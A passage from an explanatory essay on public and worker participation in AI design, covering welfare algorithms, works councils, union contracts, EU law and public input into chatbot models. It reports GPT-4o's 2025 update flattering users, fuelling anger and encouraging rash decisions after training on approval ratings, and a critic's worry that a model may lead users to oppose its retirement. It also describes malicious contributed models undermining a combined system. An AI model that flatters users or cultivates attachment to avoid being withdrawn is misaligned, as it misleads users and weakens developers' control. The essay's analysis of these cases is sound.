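Amsterdam did better at disclosing what it had done. Members could see that the model no longer used age, and the city gave journalists several versions of the model along with test results. But a recipient who read only the public Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check would not learn that the pilot had failed. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, marks the program as out of use but still lists among its advantages that it treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff.

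Giving the council a veto could have had drawbacks, even though the council had feared discrimination and the pilot produced some. While developing the program, the city discovered that its caseworkers were more likely to flag women and Dutch citizens wrongly. It might never have measured this if the council had stopped the project in March 2022. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was a decision to go back to their biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. A veto would also have left more people facing needless investigations if the pilot had succeeded.

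Fifteen people also can't be sure they speak for about 35,000 recipients, and other residents have a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation should never replace democratic politics, especially where officials use the coercive power of the law. That suggests the elected city council should have decided. Its members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, complained that the city was informing them when it could have asked them to vote.

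It would have been better if the Participation Council had published its advice and the city council had voted before the program was used to judge real applicants. Recipients would still have had no veto, but officials would have found it harder to proceed without answering them.

### When an employer needs agreement

Defenders of participation can reply that Amsterdam's recipients had only a right to be heard, and that people with stronger rights are harder to ignore. German employees, for example, have stronger rights through their works councils. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer must tell the council about planned technology and discuss it. The employer also needs the council's agreement on some subjects, including shift times and any technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal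 numbers from each side and a neutral chair.

This is stronger than consultation but weaker than a veto. A private hospital with a works council could not simply impose a rostering program, because the program would set shift times and probably record how people work. But the works council could not block it forever either, since the conciliation board might side with the hospital. (Public and church hospitals have staff bodies under separate rules.)

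Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, report how such rights work in practice. They surveyed managers at 440 German firms in 2025 for the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, and interviewed works council members at 233 of those firms.

| Stage | Works councils involved |
|---|---|
| Introducing new technology | 53% |
| Monitoring its use | 44% |
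| Planning it | 35% |

The figures cover new technology in general, including AI. Councils take part least in planning, although that is when firms make the key design decisions, as Krzywdzinski and Wotschack point out. The law may be partly responsible, because councils' right to discuss a plan is weaker than their right to agree on monitoring. By the time the stronger right applies, the firm may already have chosen the program.

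About half of the councils described a cooperative relationship with management. The other half reported that managers did not regularly involve them. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack say these councils repeatedly have to fight even for rights the law guarantees. Involvement had not changed significantly since a similar survey in 2024.

However, written agreements on AI have become more common. Four firms reported one in 2024, and 31 did in 2025. The 2025 survey covered some different firms, but the number also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 firms that took part in both years, so the increase is real. Agreements are still few, given that 62% of the firms in the 2025 survey were using AI in regular operations. Some firms without an AI agreement may have a broader agreement on computer systems that covers it. These counts also wouldn't distinguish an agreement that gives staff control over a program's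 objective from one that promises them a training course.

A works council needs knowledge to use its rights. In 2025, 37% of the council members interviewed at firms with AI said management had told them enough to understand the systems in use, up from 25% a year earlier. Since 2021, German councils have been able to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense, but only 17% had done so. In 28% of cases, management and the council disagreed about what counts as AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that one reason could be that employers can avoid paying for the expert by calling the program ordinary software.

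All the firms had works councils, so the survey can't show how much less influence staff would have without one. It also didn't cover health care or firms with fewer than 50 employees. But it is good evidence that a legal right doesn't guarantee involvement, since the councils all had the same rights and about half still struggled to take part.

### American union contracts

Most American workers have no equivalent of a works council, so unions have to win such rights by bargaining. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025. He asked whether their contracts required employers to do any of six things with tools that monitor or manage staff:

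- notify workers before introducing them
- explain how the employer will use the data
- limit which data the employer collects
- give workers access to the data
- let workers correct it
- let workers dispute decisions based on it

About 38% of members reported at least one of these. Notice was the most common and access to data the least common. Of the six, only a limit on data restricts the tool's design, and none would let workers help choose its objective. Most members said they had no meaningful input into how their employer used technology.

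Members whose contracts contained more of these protections did feel they had more input. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published the survey, each additional protection was associated with a score 0.21 points higher on a five-point agreement scale, after adjusting for differences in workers' backgrounds, industries and unions. By that estimate, a member with all six protections would score about 1.3 points higher than a member with none.

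The protections may not have caused all of this difference. A union strong enough to win them may also give members influence in other ways, such as through a good local representative. The survey recorded what members believed was in their contracts, and close to half did not know enough to say. Active members are probably more likely both to know their contract and to feel that someone listens to them.

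Unions may not want to design software. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes American unions bargaining to prevent AI from eliminating jobs, limit surveillance and secure a share of the productivity gains. For a nurse worried about her job, a guarantee that the hospital won't dismiss anyone could be worth more than a vote on the program's weights. The guarantee would also leave the hospital free to run the program as it liked.

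Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, compared negotiations over AI in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa for the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work. They found that workers' representatives achieved more when employers could not easily escape the negotiations, institutions supported workers' collective voice, and unions stood up for a broad range of workers. A company can avoid negotiating over data labelling by sending the work to a country with weaker unions, which a hospital can't do with nursing. This helps explain why the people who do the work Sloane and colleagues describe have so little influence over AI. Case studies can't measure how much each condition matters, but the first condition fits the German evidence well, because a conciliation board works by making it pointless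 for an employer to walk away.

### Being told and being asked

European law has added several rights over AI at work, and they differ a great deal in strength:

| Right | What the employer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell staff about the tool | The EU's AI Act, for high-risk systems at work |
| Consultation | Hear staff representatives, then decide | The EU's Platform Work Directive |
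| Joint decision | Reach agreement, or accept a ruling from a conciliation board | German law on shift times and monitoring |

The AI Act's upcoming duty to inform workers has some value even if it gives them no say in the decision, because nurses who know a program is coming can organise against it.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must explain their automated systems to the people who work through them, and a human must make any decision to close someone's account. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems, and large platforms must pay for an expert to advise those representatives. A company that wanted to cap couriers' fees, as one of the delivery firms did at £45, would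 probably have to discuss the plan with them first, but it could then go ahead. The right to be consulted is also limited to couriers who legally count as employees, so the self-employed get only explanations and human review.

The European Commission wants a Quality Jobs Act that could extend similar protections to other workplaces. It began consulting unions and employers in December 2025 on subjects including AI and algorithmic management, and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year. As of December 2026 the Act is not law, so nurses can't rely on it.

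### Patients, claimants and customers

Nearly all of these rights belong to employees, because they grew out of bargaining between workers and employers. Patients, job applicants and customers have no works council, though customers can sometimes take their money elsewhere. AI already affects some applicants, since about 11% of the German firms in the Weizenbaum survey were using it for a first look at applications. Stronger rights for staff could leave these groups worse off. For example, a works council and a hospital could lawfully agree on a scheduling program that gives nurses more free weekends but leaves the wards short of experienced staff on Sundays.

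The AI Act offers some protection to people outside the workplace. Public bodies will have to assess how some high-risk systems affect people's rights before using them, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. A claimant who lost her benefits could use this to learn what part a program played in the decision. The explanation would not help her change what the program looks for, and the Act does not require a city to consult claimants during the assessment.

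The German model would be difficult to copy for these groups. Employees can elect representatives because an employer knows who they are and they usually stay for years. A patients' organisation would need different rights, such as to see the program's test results and to get a written answer to its objections. For a public program such as Smart Check, the elected council could have the power to refuse, provided officials ask it before building the program.

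## Can the public shape a model that millions of people use?

A city council can refuse a program that its welfare office wants to use, but it has no such power over the general-purpose model behind a chatbot. A general-purpose model is a large AI model on which companies build many tools. The same model might help a nurse write to her manager, a student in Kenya revise for an exam and a programmer find a bug. Anyone who wanted to design it with its users would first have to decide which users to invite and which uses to discuss.

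Harini Suresh and colleagues argue in *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) that foundation models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much power the people affected can have over them. They give two reasons. First, companies control most of these models and have little to gain from sharing that control, since working with advocacy groups could expose them to public criticism or regulators. Second, participatory design relies on what people know about a particular place or job, whereas the makers of a general-purpose model want rules that work everywhere. In one of their examples, a high-school teacher could judge the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but would have much less to go on if a company asked her whether being respectful matters more than conveying clear intentions. This second problem would remain even if a government or a charity owned the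 model.

Interviews from the same period support the first reason. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at companies developing AI, between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees said that participation was expensive, that the work was scattered around each company, and that nobody had an incentive to be open about it. Some worried about exploiting participants. The companies' efforts gave participants no power to make decisions. Groves and colleagues chose some interviewees because they had already shown interest in participation, so other staff may well have been less keen. The industry was only beginning to sell chatbots to the public at the time, and some companies have since tried more ambitious methods.

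Another difficulty is that AI models change quickly. The engineers in Yamanashi spent about a year revising a rostering program with the staff of one hospital. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly its first year, and replaced it a few months later. A committee working at Yamanashi's pace would have finished its advice after most people had stopped using the model.

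Members of the public have still influenced these models by rating answers, protesting, joining panels and contributing models of their own. But somebody has to turn what they say or do into a change in the model's behaviour, and that person usually works for the company.

### What a thumbs-up does

Developers first train a model to predict text. They then adjust it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

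Much of the scoring starts with people who compare two answers to the same question. A second model learns from their choices to give any answer a score. Developers often assume that a person's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A is one point ahead. The second model can then score answers that no person has read. Suresh and colleagues class this method as consultation because the people who compare answers are typically contractors or online workers, and the developers decide what counts as a better answer.

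ChatGPT's users can also press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company added these ratings to the training signals for an update to GPT-4o, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The training already combined several weighted signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe.

The weight matters when the two signals favour different answers. Suppose a man tells the chatbot he is about to quit his job to sell homemade candles. The main signal favours an answer that mentions the risks, while users' ratings favour one that calls the plan brilliant.

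| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings | Score if ratings count for 10% | Score if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the risks | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Once users' ratings are given a weight of more than about 29%, the flattering answer wins, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. Someone has to choose that weight, just as someone has to set the price of a late change to a roster.

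OpenAI thinks something like this happened, with the new signal and other changes in the same update weakening the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Besides flattering people, the updated model's answers fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Most of OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

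People who think design should be left to experts could fairly cite this as evidence, since the experts doubted what users liked and were right. However, OpenAI never asked users whether they wanted a chatbot that flattered everybody. Each user judged only the answers they received, and a man can enjoy praise for his candle business without wanting a chatbot that praises every business. No single user sees enough conversations to notice that pattern.

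The episode is therefore evidence mainly against using approval as an objective. It is weaker evidence against asking people to think about how a chatbot should behave, though a panel that spent an afternoon with the update might have liked it too. Longer experience with it would probably have helped more. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up.

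The company also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. It promised a choice of personalities and new ways to collect "democratic feedback". Letting people choose avoids many disputes, but it doesn't protect others affected by their choices, such as the wife of a man whose chatbot, at his request, keeps telling him to resign from his job.

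Users' ratings had a large effect on the model, but OpenAI decided to count them, chose how much weight to give them, released the update and withdrew it. Someone who pressed the thumbs-up button could not have known that doing so would help make ChatGPT more flattering.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many people posted under the tag #keep4o that they wanted the old model back. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold and robotic. OpenAI relented and temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that other companies' software would lose access to GPT-4o in February.

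People objected to the removal of GPT-4o for different reasons. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of the 1,482 posts studied, or 27%, expressed an emotional attachment to the model. Other posts came from people who had spent a lot of time fitting it into their work, and one called its removal without notice a huge blow to business. Paying customers also objected to losing the choice of model, and one wanted to be able to "pick who I talk to".

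*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of about 57,000 posts. Nearly 10% were about users' rights and AI governance, and about 11% were about organising the campaign. Some were about how a company should retire a model, including how much notice it should give and whether the replacement was ready. Feenberg would recognise these demands. Unlike the Minitel's users, who never had to ask for anything, these users stated their complaint in terms that a company could turn into a policy.

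Critics of the campaign worry that the model helped produce it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its withdrawal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a user in Japan who had lost something "like a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. If users' approval shapes training, and training makes some people attached to a model, a company that gives in to protests may end up keeping whichever model is hardest to give up, even if another would serve users better.

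This is a serious objection to treating the campaign as a vote, and it would apply to any tool that its users had come to depend on. But it doesn't answer the complaints about work, and dependence can make a sudden withdrawal worse. Someone who relies on a chatbot because she has nobody else to talk to may need more warning than a programmer who can switch in an afternoon. There is therefore a strong case for long notice and help with the change, whether or not the attachment was healthy. That case is much stronger than the one for keeping a model as long as anyone wants it, because its maker may have found that it harms people.

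Neither collection of posts shows what most users wanted. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the difference, had little reason to write about it. The campaign won a delay, and possibly made OpenAI more careful about later retirements, but the company decided how long the delay would last.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

A panel can represent the public better than a protest, because its organiser can choose people who resemble the population instead of relying on the angriest to turn up. The best-documented attempt to shape a model this way involved Anthropic, which at the time trained its Claude models partly with a written list of principles that it called a constitution. The model compared two possible answers using a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Its choices replaced some of the human ratings used in training, so changing the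 principles could change the model.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write such a list. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements and required 30 votes before anyone could add a new one. The public cast 38,252 votes and submitted more than a thousand statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or off the subject, which left 275.

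Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then ranked the statements with a measure that rewards agreement between groups:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A is three times as large as group B. If 98% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, it has 86% support overall but scores only 0.49. A statement with 85% support in group A and 86% in group B has slightly less support overall but scores 0.73. The project's cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would have passed. This scoring method gives a minority much more protection than a simple majority vote does.

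The researchers set the cutoff so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's list. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on being objective and on helping people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than warned against bad. The resulting models were about equally good at language (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and at maths (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the facts, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. It was also more likely to answer some awkward questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked,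 it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Because everything else was the same, the differences between the models came from their constitutions, but not necessarily from the public's input. A few experts told to write 95 principles about fairness and accessibility might have achieved the same reduction in bias, but the project didn't test this. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

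Suresh and colleagues object that the method removed the most controversial statements, such as whether a model should put the individual or the common good first. Requiring agreement protects minorities, but it also means that if two groups can't agree on a question, the public's list leaves it out, and the developers or the training data determine how the model handles it. The list also gave no guidance on what to do when its principles conflict. Under one principle, the model should choose the most friendly answer, while others required honesty, so the list wouldn't help the man with the candle business.

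Outsiders had some control over the process. Saffron Huang, a founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, told Democracy Technologies, a news site, that her organisation had kept editorial control throughout. That is a good safeguard against a company rewriting awkward answers. But the panel couldn't require Anthropic to use the list in the models it sold, or stop it from selling a model.

### OpenAI asks for rankings

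OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. It wanted to know whether the public agreed with the Model Spec, the document it publishes to describe how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. This deals with part of the problem of the high-school teacher, because judging a particular answer is easier than ranking abstract values.

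The company had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI chose the requests, and different ones could have produced more disagreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the AI model that did the ranking had been trained on data about human preferences. The model may sometimes have agreed with people because of that training, not because the Model Spec required that answer.

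To turn the disagreements into changes, a researcher read the responses and proposed new wording, while an AI model separately looked for patterns and drafted its own proposals. OpenAI staff then accepted, postponed or rejected the proposals. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary of the results, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported allowing political messages tailored to particular people, which the company rejected, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed pending more research.

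OpenAI had good reason to be careful about the political messages, because participants judged one conversation at a time. A message that seems harmless in one conversation could become mass manipulation if a campaign sent a different version to every voter. Flattery raised the same problem. But OpenAI also sells the product, and it won't always be this easy to tell whether the public has made a mistake or wants something the company finds inconvenient. Participants had no way to appeal, and OpenAI didn't check with them that its proposals reflected what they meant. It did publish the data and explain its decisions, so it did better than many smaller projects at showing people what became of their advice.

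### Who approved the rules in 2026

OpenAI returned to the same study in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 requests. Participants had rated or written these criteria. A rating of 10 meant an answer should certainly do what the criterion described, and −10 meant it should certainly avoid it. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for example, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides.

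The criteria show where participants disagree, which a single ranking does not. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary, and others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues published a full version of the criteria that keeps such conflicts and a short version with up to four compatible criteria per request. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views.

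They also tested whether scores based on the criteria predict what people like. In a follow-up with 982 participants, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is a modest result for predicting an individual's choices, but no single score can predict everyone's preferences correctly, because people disagree. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons.

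OpenAI offers the criteria as a diagnostic tool and states that they represent the participants' views, not its own. Anyone can now use them to show that a model doesn't behave as the participants wanted, but OpenAI has no obligation to respond.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company revises the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from many departments approves the final version. The public can comment, and OpenAI says these comments have led to many changes since 2024. In a later post about training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI wrote that deciding which values AI should have "requires societal deliberation and collective input". Under the March procedure, OpenAI's staff would still decide whether to approve the results of any such deliberation.

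Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits several Claude models as co-authors and thanks people at the company and outside reviewers. Outside reviewers can catch mistakes, but they don't represent the public as the thousand Americans on Polis were meant to.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review's online pages, objects that the document makes Anthropic the final authority over Claude. It adds that such a thorough text makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. For example, legislatures and treaties should determine whether armies use AI to choose bombing targets, and the answer shouldn't depend on one chief executive's character.

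OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view of long, detailed rules. It argues that publishing them helps people tell a deliberate choice from a fault and gives them something definite to criticise. This seems right, since a secret rulebook would be harder to challenge. But it doesn't answer the essay's first objection, because people who dislike a rule can still only try to persuade the company to change it, switch to a different chatbot or push for a new law.

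### Contributing a model instead of an opinion

If companies won't share control of their models, people could try to build one from parts they control. For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote to 236 researchers around the world and obtained 61 language models that academic groups had trained for their own purposes. They combined up to 32 of these models in 14 different ways.

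Some of these methods send each question to whichever model seems best suited to it. Others have the models revise their answers after receiving one another's, or combine the numbers inside the models to make a new model. The methods that only picked a model often got worse as more models were added, because picking the right one became harder. The three best methods all involved further training, so that the models adapted to each other.

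The most successful systems beat the strongest single models in the comparison by up to 15.42% across 15 tests. One of those single models, Llama 3.1 405B, was more than twice the size of all 32 contributed models combined. Feng and colleagues mainly compared their systems with open models from 2024, when researchers trained most of the contributed models. The comparison is therefore a fair test of combining models, but it is little guide to how such a system would perform against the best models of late 2026. Some of the combinations also needed more computing power than a single call to Llama 3.1 405B.

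The variety of the models mattered as well as their number. When the researchers kept the number at eight but made the models more varied, performance rose by an average of 13.8%. On a test of recognising which values a situation involves and whether an action supports them, the best system scored 77.3%, while two large single models scored between 53.7% and 56.3%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 50.5%. These results are unusually direct support for the argument that a wider range of contributors can make a better tool, though the contributors were all researchers. Models from people who speak less common languages or work outside universities might have improved the collection further.

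People took part in this project by agreeing to let it use a model that already existed. Most people can't train a model, so a night nurse could take part only if someone built a tool to turn her comments into a model. Feng and colleagues leave that tool to future work. They also say that they gave contributors no collective control. The researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they suggest that a later version could let the contributed models vote using the Borda count, as the participants' models did in Pittsburgh.

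Unlike survey participants, contributors can withdraw their models, and the organisers can then rebuild the system without them. This resembles the position of the Māori speakers who kept control of their recordings. Withdrawal is probably a weak threat when one model in 32 leaves, and a much stronger one if half leave together. Some of the methods also make each contribution harder to recognise. To combine the numbers inside the models, for example, the researchers first trained identical copies of another model, Qwen 2.5, to imitate each contributed model.

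Opening contributions to everyone also lets in people with bad intentions. When two of eight models were malicious, one method that picks a single model for each question lost up to 73% of its accuracy, because it sent most questions to a malicious one. One person could also take over such a system by submitting many copies of the same model. Methods that blended all the contributions resisted both attacks better. Someone would still have to check who was contributing, and whoever did so would have considerable power over the result.

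### Building on somebody else's model

Co-design arguably suits only the local tools that people build on general-purpose models. A hospital can meet with its nurses to discuss a chatbot that answers roster questions, regardless of who made the underlying model. The hospital knows who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, and the nurses can reject it.

Suresh and colleagues largely accept this, but they think local groups need help. They propose a "subfloor", a layer between the general model and the local tool that would hold shared data, tests and rules for a whole field such as health care. A union, a charity or a local government might own it. They imagine a program that listens to patients' appointments and writes up the notes. One clinic wouldn't have enough recordings to check whether the program works for every accent, and having hundreds of clinics try separately would be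 wasteful. Patients' groups could pool recordings from their communities, train a shared speech model and look for known problems, such as bias in assessing pain. Each clinic could then decide with its own patients whether to use the program.

The clinic case, like their other two, is hypothetical, but it shows how one group's work could reach thousands of people without a single panel having to represent them all. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the model's maker, the patients' groups and the clinic can each blame the others if something goes wrong.

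Local builders also inherit other people's choices. Training a general model further on local data may not remove the biases it already has. Companies also limit what builders can change. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a business that builds on the company's models can change defaults, such as tone, but not the company's hard rules. Many of those rules are sensible, such as not helping people make bombs. But nurses working on a hospital chatbot couldn't change a rule they disagreed with, even if they made their own decisions democratically.

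The model may also become unavailable. If a hospital had spent months designing a chatbot with its nurses and had built it on GPT-4o, it would have had to switch to another model in February 2026, and the nurses would have had to check again whether the answers were clear and safe. The hospital could avoid this by using a model it can download and keep, but that model's makers would still have chosen its training data.

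Groups in the middle layer could put pressure on the companies above them. In one of the imagined cases, writers object to AI companies using their work without permission. A single writer has little bargaining power, but a union such as the NewsGuild, which represents media workers in North America, could offer a licence covering many writers' work and negotiate the price. Hospitals could refuse to buy from any company that didn't promise a year's notice before retiring a model, or didn't let them test the replacement first. Suresh and colleagues warn that a body covering a very large field could become as remote as the companies it deals with. An organisation that bargained for every nurse in a country would be more likely than one ward to win that year's notice, but also more likely to overlook the nurses who work nights.
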